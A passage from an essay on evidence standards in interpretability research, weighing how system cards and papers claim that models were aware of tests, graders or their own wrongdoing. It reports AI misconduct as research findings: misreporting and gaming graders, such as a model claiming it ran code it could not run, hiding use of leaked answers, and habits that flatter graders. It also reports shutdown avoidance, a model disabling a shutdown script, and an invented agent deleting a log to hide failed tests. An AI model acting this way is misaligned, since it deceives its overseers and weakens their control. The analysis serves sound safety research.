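It also relies on agreement between tools. In the cover-ups, SAE features and verbalizer descriptions largely agreed. Because the two tools work differently, their agreement makes it less likely that one of them malfunctioned. But both read activations from the same model processing the same text. If a passage about removing traces produces activations associated with secrecy for an innocent reason, both tools will indicate secrecy, so their likelihood ratios can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

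Disagreement between methods should count too. In the episode with the deleted test file, Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because so many tokens gave the same result, and suggested that its SAEs might be too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, since SAEs often miss concepts. But if agreement strengthens a finding and disagreement never weakens it, agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

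Selecting cases where two tools agree creates a similar problem. Anthropic illustrates unverbalized evaluation awareness with four transcripts that the verbalizer flagged and a separate probe ranked in its top 5%, although the two measures correlated only weakly. Even if the measures were unrelated, about 5 in every 100 transcripts flagged by the verbalizer would be in the probe's top 5%. The four examples show that such cases can be found, but they provide little evidence about how reliable either tool is.

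The last kind of support is the model's own words. When it calls its approach "sneaky" or acknowledges that a block was right, that is evidence about its conduct that we can get without an interpretability tool. Such words also make the internal readings less informative, because a secrecy feature is likely to fire on a text that contains "sneaky". The readings add most when the text contains no such words, as with the secrecy features that fired during the plan to get around the safety classifier. In that case, though, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate.

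### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains the statement quoted at the start of this account, that the model "is aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive. Anthropic is more cautious in the detailed section, where it warns that a verbalizer's descriptions alone indicate only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The summary omits this warning, which is nearly the distinction between a feature's presence and its causal involvement.

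The examples don't always keep to this line. In one, the model gave up an exhaustive literature search after a single step, with 2.43 million tokens left. The verbalizer's output mentioned an exhausted token budget. Anthropic writes that this suggests the early stop "was driven in part by" a mistaken association, but reports no intervention on that association. In another example, the model suspected a test and refused a harmful request, and Anthropic states that it can't determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

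The same system card includes a new causal test of grader awareness, the question left open for Claude Mythos Preview. In another version of the model, Anthropic inhibited three vectors built from prompts about graded coding. It then counted three habits that graders seemed to reward: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising good conduct, and declaring that the work follows the user's instructions. All three became less common, and the graders gave fewer high scores. Scores fell most when Anthropic inhibited the vector whose prompts described exploiting a grader most specifically.

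This raises the claim about grader awareness from presence to involvement, but only on average and only for matters of presentation. The steering had little apparent effect on the content of the solutions, and Anthropic did not report steering towards grader awareness to see whether the model would cheat more. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the three habits but lowered the measured awareness only modestly, so something else contributes to the habits. The false declaration about macros resembles the third habit, but nobody has tested whether the same representation produced it.

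Anthropic also repeated the evaluation-awareness experiment on Claude Mythos 5, with five control vectors and a steering strength of 0.01 times the typical activation length instead of 0.1. Of the three evaluation-awareness vectors, the one for behaving differently when observed clearly reduced talk of being tested and increased misbehaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. But some of the control vectors changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so it is harder to attribute the increase to a change in test awareness. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often wrote down a relevant concern and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic infers that awareness of a test may contribute more to acting on concerns than to noticing them.

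Different measures of the model's awareness of being tested agreed poorly. Verbalizer descriptions, probes, and the model's answers to a follow-up question all distinguished audits from real use, but were only weakly positively correlated with one another. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness or may be noisy. Until researchers know which, "the model was aware of being tested" doesn't describe a single, well-defined state.

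One behavioural experiment bears more directly on concealment. Anthropic gave models tasks whose answers had leaked into the files, and in some runs the prompt called using such information "cheating". In those runs, models were less likely to mention the leaked information in their final explanations, and Anthropic concludes that they are less honest about actions labelled this way. When asked directly afterwards, the models admitted seeing the leak in the vast majority of cases. Comparing runs with and without the label is the right kind of test for a conduct claim, because the label changes how the act looks while the leak stays in place. But a model that decided to ignore the leaked answer would also have less reason to mention it, so the comparison should include only runs in which the model used the answer.

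Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has categories called "awareness of wrongdoing" and "fabrication awareness". They come from verbalizer descriptions of an early version's activations, which a Claude-based investigator interpreted and people reviewed. The white-box section reports no causal test. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The verbalizer's output described an invented account of an experiment.

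The statement was certainly false, as the transcript shows. The model plausibly knew it was false, since the conversation made clear that no code had been run. But a model can fail to use a fact in its context, and a verbalizer might detect the fact whether or not the model used it. A simple first test would be to ask the model in a fresh continuation whether it had run the code. A truthful answer would show that the model could report the information.

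Anthropic has a stronger basis for "knew" in a test called MASK, which first elicits a model's belief and then puts the model under pressure to contradict it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert, for example, that the moon landing was fake when a system prompt asked it to. In its reasoning, the model identified such claims as false and the request as low in harm. The elicited belief and the reasoning are both evidence separate from the false statement, so the case for knowledge doesn't depend on a feature's label. Intent to deceive is less certain, because the model was following an instruction and may have treated the task as a performance.

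The evaluation-awareness scores that cheema discusses for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are a judge's interpretation of internal readouts. Even a high score doesn't replace a run without the awareness to see whether the model's choice changes.

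## How findings should be graded and reported

Anthropic's system cards, like many interpretability papers, describe results in stronger terms than the experiments support. Joshi and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They placed each method and claim on a rung of Pearl's ladder. Probing is on the lowest rung, association, as are phrases such as "predicts" and "is decodable from". Patching, ablation and steering are on the middle rung, intervention, as are "mediates" and "is sufficient for". Words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" are on the top rung because they can suggest that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

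Joshi and colleagues could score 185 of the claims. Of these, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used wording from a higher rung than their method's. Most were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The other 23 were two rungs too high, such as a probing result reported as what a model "encodes". The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement.

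The exact figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with human oversight, and seven language models then repeated it from a fixed prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for the wording of claims, the latter below Joshi and colleagues' target of 0.6. The share of claims that went too far ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found 42% when it repeated the coding.

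The share of claims judged to go too far depends heavily on the word "encodes", which researchers often use to mean only "is decodable from". The study's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Reclassifying the 12 claims that went too far only because of conventional phrases like this one lowers the share to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that the findings themselves may be sound.

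Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. One such assumption is that a patch does not activate a normally unused route. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure of success, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces, as enough to support a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and used a single coder, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

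Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds almost no evidence, because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, which gives 0.26 on a similar scale. The number of papers that relied on a measure of success was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement shows how unclearly papers state their assumptions, but an unclear coding scheme would also lower agreement.

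### What a report should disclose

Lin and Liu would require five things of any paper that makes a causal claim:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
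5. Explain how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the model uses to pick the name, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour being studied. Lin and Liu take the idea from economics, where authors routinely explain why their data support a causal conclusion. They accept that the section could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that it has substance.

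Forensic reporting rules start from the competing accounts, called propositions. In Europe, the framework comes from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015), whose guideline covers evaluative reports and the case files behind them. NIST's *Communicating Forensic Findings* lists guidance on propositions, the data scientists use to assess the strength of a finding, and the meaning of a likelihood ratio. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), laboratories should report at activity level as far as possible, although experts were often still reporting at source level. In the National Institute of Forensic Science Australia New Zealand's *An Introductory Guide to Evaluative Reporting* (2024), scientists set the propositions and write down what they expect to find under each one before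 they start the analysis.

The forensic rules require a rival explanation, but Lin and Liu's norm does not. A researcher who found that an ablation reduced deletions could list every assumption about the ablation without considering that the agent was removing confidential files. The norm adds a requirement to test the assumptions, which is easier with a model that researchers can rerun than with a crime. A report on the invented case of the deleted log could combine the rules and the norm as follows.

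| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | Involvement, on average |
| Proposition | Information about concealment helped produce the deletions. |
| Alternative | The ablation reduced deletions by weakening the agent's representation of deleting files. |
| Expectations, written beforehand | Under the proposition, the ablated agent still deletes temporary files when asked. Under the alternative, it deletes fewer of those as well. |
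| Assumptions | The average is a realistic replacement value, and the ablation activates no unused route. A second replacement value tests both in part. |
| Data relied on | 200 test projects, the texts behind the feature's label, and the number of features and layers searched |
| Scope | This version of the model, layer 20, clean-up tasks |

The expectations are easier to leave out than the other entries, and harder to reconstruct later. A researcher who names the alternative only after seeing the results can pick one that the results already exclude.

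### Minimum controls for each claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of a website that assesses interpretability methods, grades probing on a single scale. A claim based on a probe alone is "Proposed". Intervening along the probe's direction can raise it to "Causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can raise it to "Mechanistically supported". The scale rewards the right experiments, but it gives one grade for both a feature's presence and its causal involvement. If an intervention along a "concealment" direction changes how often the agent deletes files, the claim moves up a grade, even though the direction may track confidential documents rather than concealment. Separate grades would show that the label has weaker support than the direction's causal involvement.

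The table below is a proposal along those lines, but interpretability researchers have not adopted it as a standard. X stands for the concept in question.

| Method | Claim | Minimum controls | Strongest sentence permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Presence | A control task, and new texts in which likely correlates are absent or reversed | "A linear probe detects X at this layer, on texts of this kind, with this accuracy." |
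| SAE feature or verbalizer | Presence | Hit and false-alarm rates on relevant texts, and a second dictionary or several token positions | "This output is so many times as probable on texts about X as on similar texts about Y." |
| Probe, SAE feature or verbalizer | Involvement | No control is enough without an intervention | "Information about X was available, and nobody has tested whether the model used it." |
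| Ablation | Involvement | Size-matched random removals, a second replacement value, and related tasks | "Replacing this component with its average lowered the rate from p to q on these prompts." |
| Patching | Involvement | Prompts that differ only in X, patches in both directions, and a patch of the whole component | "What differs between these prompts can affect the behaviour through this location." |
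| Steering | Involvement | A change of natural size, vectors for rival concepts, and a check that the output is coherent | "Moving the activation this far along this direction changed the rate from p to q." |
| Ablation, patching or steering | Presence | The same label tests as for a probe or feature | Without those tests: "This direction affects the behaviour", with no concept named |
| Intervention on continuations of one transcript | Involvement in one episode | Several cut points, a stated replacement, and enough continuations | "Of the deletions from this point, between 67% and 78% depended on this component keeping its value." |
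| Any of these | Conduct | A stated definition, and a change of circumstances under which the rival accounts predict different behaviour | "By this definition, the results favour hiding the log over tidying up." |

Barez and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis with different random seeds, paraphrased inputs and other checkpoints of the model, and testing control behaviours that the component should not affect. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also suggest checking for cases that an SAE feature misses. A general feature can fail to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature activates instead, a problem called absorption. For example, the "concealment" feature might never activate on documents withheld from auditors if the dictionary has a separate feature for those.

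Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that might well have each passed a checklist but reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right and that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

Rerunning the experiments catches other errors. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces an AI system that evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents. The system checks whether conclusions match the evidence, results reproduce, and findings hold beyond the original setting. A rerun could confirm that deletions fell from 90 to 30 without revealing that the feature's label was wrong.

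### One overclaim at each level

The rewritten sentences in this table use the invented numbers for the deleted log.

| Level | Overclaimed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "The concealment feature fired strongly." | "The feature labelled 'concealment' had a value of 8.2, compared with about 40 on the texts behind its label." |
| Presence | "The model saw the log as something to hide." | "The feature fires on 95% of texts about concealment and 40% of other texts about deleting files, so its firing is weak evidence that the activation held information about concealment." |
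| Involvement | "The concealment feature drove the deletion." | "Ablating the feature just before the command reduced deletions from 90 to 30 in 100 restarts." |
| Conduct | "The model knowingly hid the failed tests." | "The agent deleted the log less often when told that the auditors had no access. This is more probable if it was hiding the tests than if it was removing confidential files." |

Published claims can be reworded in the same way. Anthropic wrote that a model's early stop in a literature search "was driven in part by" a mistaken association. It could have written that the verbalizer's output mentioned an exhausted token budget when the model stopped, and that nobody had tested whether this contributed to the stop.

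### Could researchers report a likelihood ratio?

Researchers can already calculate a numerical likelihood ratio for a presence claim. To do so, they need labelled texts from the relevant setting, including some that contain the concept's likely correlates but not the concept itself. They also need to know how often the feature fires in ordinary use.

The number of control texts limits how large a likelihood ratio researchers can justify. If a feature fires on none of 200 control texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With a hit rate of 95%, the data support a ratio of at least 63. Supporting a ratio of 950 would take about 3,000 control texts without one false alarm. DNA laboratories can justify ratios of a billion without testing a billion people because genetic theory lets them multiply the frequencies of separate markers, but no comparable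 theory exists for features.

To evaluate an involvement claim, researchers need models in which they already know what causes the deletions. Information about concealment would cause them in some models, while in others the same information would be present but something else would cause them. Researchers would apply the same ablation to every model and count how often it reduced deletions.

Readers can't tell from a ratio alone how uncertain it is. The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05 used for the deleted log, which give a ratio of 14, could come from 14 of 20 models in the first group and 1 of 20 in the second. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 97. If the starting odds are 1 to 4, the probability that concealment was involved could be anything from 34% to 96%. Even with 200 models in each group, the interval would run from about 8 to 26.

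Researchers have trained models to have a known habit, such as the one that writes type hints when it detects a test. These models are a start, but the training determines their behavior directly and their internal workings only indirectly. Small networks with hand-written weights have fully known causes, but they are very unlike Claude. Either way, a ratio measured on one set of models may not apply to another.

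Conduct claims are more honestly reported in words, because nobody has a collection of models known to have intended a deception, and without one a ratio would be an opinion written as a number. This is consistent with forensic practice, since ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) sets requirements for opinions based on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models. The 2026 guidance for England and Wales, which matches numbers, ranges or words to the quality of the data, would suit interpretability well. Presence claims could be reported as a number with an interval, and most involvement claims as an order of magnitude at best.

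Interpretability researchers often look at results as they arrive, change the test set, and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which makes ordinary statistics misleading. Applying a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches, for example, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each intervention as a sample from a population of inputs and interventions, and estimates the average score with intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. This would make the drop from 90 to 30 more trustworthy as a measurement, but it would not help to decide between concealment and damage to the clean-up task, because either could produce the drop.

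### Is success on useful tasks enough?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, argues for judging methods differently, by measuring progress on "proxy tasks", objective tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs rebuilt activations, and now thinks this taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team then gave SAEs lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

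They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

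The researchers considered two explanations for the model's behaviour, a drive to avoid shutdown and plain confusion, and changed the circumstances in a way that should distinguish them. The result favours confusion, although a model that preferred to keep running might also obey a firm enough order. This is a good answer to a question about behaviour, and the researchers got it without examining the model's internals. Some uses of interpretability, such as monitoring, also need no causal claim.

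When research produces a claim about a model, success on a task is not enough to support it. One of Nanda and colleagues' main examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment rate on existing tests rose from 0% to about 8% after steering against awareness of being tested. They present this as interpretability repairing a broken test. But nobody knows how often the model misbehaves outside tests, so the 8% can't be checked against a correct answer. The steering may also have encouraged misconduct directly, so relying on the 8% means accepting a claim of causal involvement despite a plausible alternative explanation.

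Joshi and colleagues reply more generally that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce the same success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues partly agree, since they warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways in which success on the task might not carry over to the goal, which is close to naming an alternative explanation.

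Some proxy tasks would also supply the validation data needed for likelihood ratios. Nanda et al. praise one in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues, who did not know the goal, to find it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can count how often each method identifies it correctly. Nanda et al. caution, though, that models built for research can have quirks that don't generalise, so likelihood ratios measured on them may not generalise either.

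Exploratory work and monitors can reasonably be judged by what they achieve. But a developer who publishes that a model "was aware" of wrongdoing is making a claim about the model, and that claim can be false even if the tool used to support it is useful.

### Evidence after an incident

AI forensics, in the sense of investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, currently gives interpretability a modest role. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) include activation probing among the techniques available to an investigator who has the model's weights, but they would treat the results as "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality".

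Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, are more sceptical. They write that nobody has yet evaluated the forensic value of methods for explaining a model's outputs. Most of these methods need suitable inputs, which investigators may not have, and the uncertainty of their results is unquantified, which makes them hard to defend in court. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary evidence, such as audit results, policies and version histories, and often to examine the model itself last. They checked their catalogue of evidence against the official investigation of a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Many of the 30 relevant items were company policies and procedures on matters such as driver training and fatigue.

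In their classification, established techniques can determine what actions an AI system performed, but linking those actions to what a user typed requires new techniques. In the case of the deleted log, the command history would prove the deletion, but it would be harder to establish whether the employee's note led to it.

The activations themselves are usually gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank them as the most short-lived evidence, since the hardware may overwrite them during a request or before the next one. Recomputing them requires the weights of the same model version and the exact text it received, including any documents or tool results the software inserted. The provider may have updated the model in the meantime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced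 it.

They also grade confidence by access. In their invented example, a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which has the weights and training data, reaches a conclusion about the cause with high confidence. The firm using the assistant has logs and reaches one with medium confidence, and an outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs reaches one with low confidence. Access limits which experiments are possible, but grading by access is a poor substitute for grading the claim. A provider with full access that reports only an active "fraud" feature is making a presence claim. If the firm replayed the conversations with and without a suspicious document and the recommendations changed, it could have better evidence about the cause.

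Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their procedure as a first scaffold, not a validated standard. Even so, a company that may later need to know whether information about concealment contributed to a deletion has to save the full input, the model version and the sampler's random numbers when the deletion happens, because an event log that records only the deletion is not enough for a rerun.
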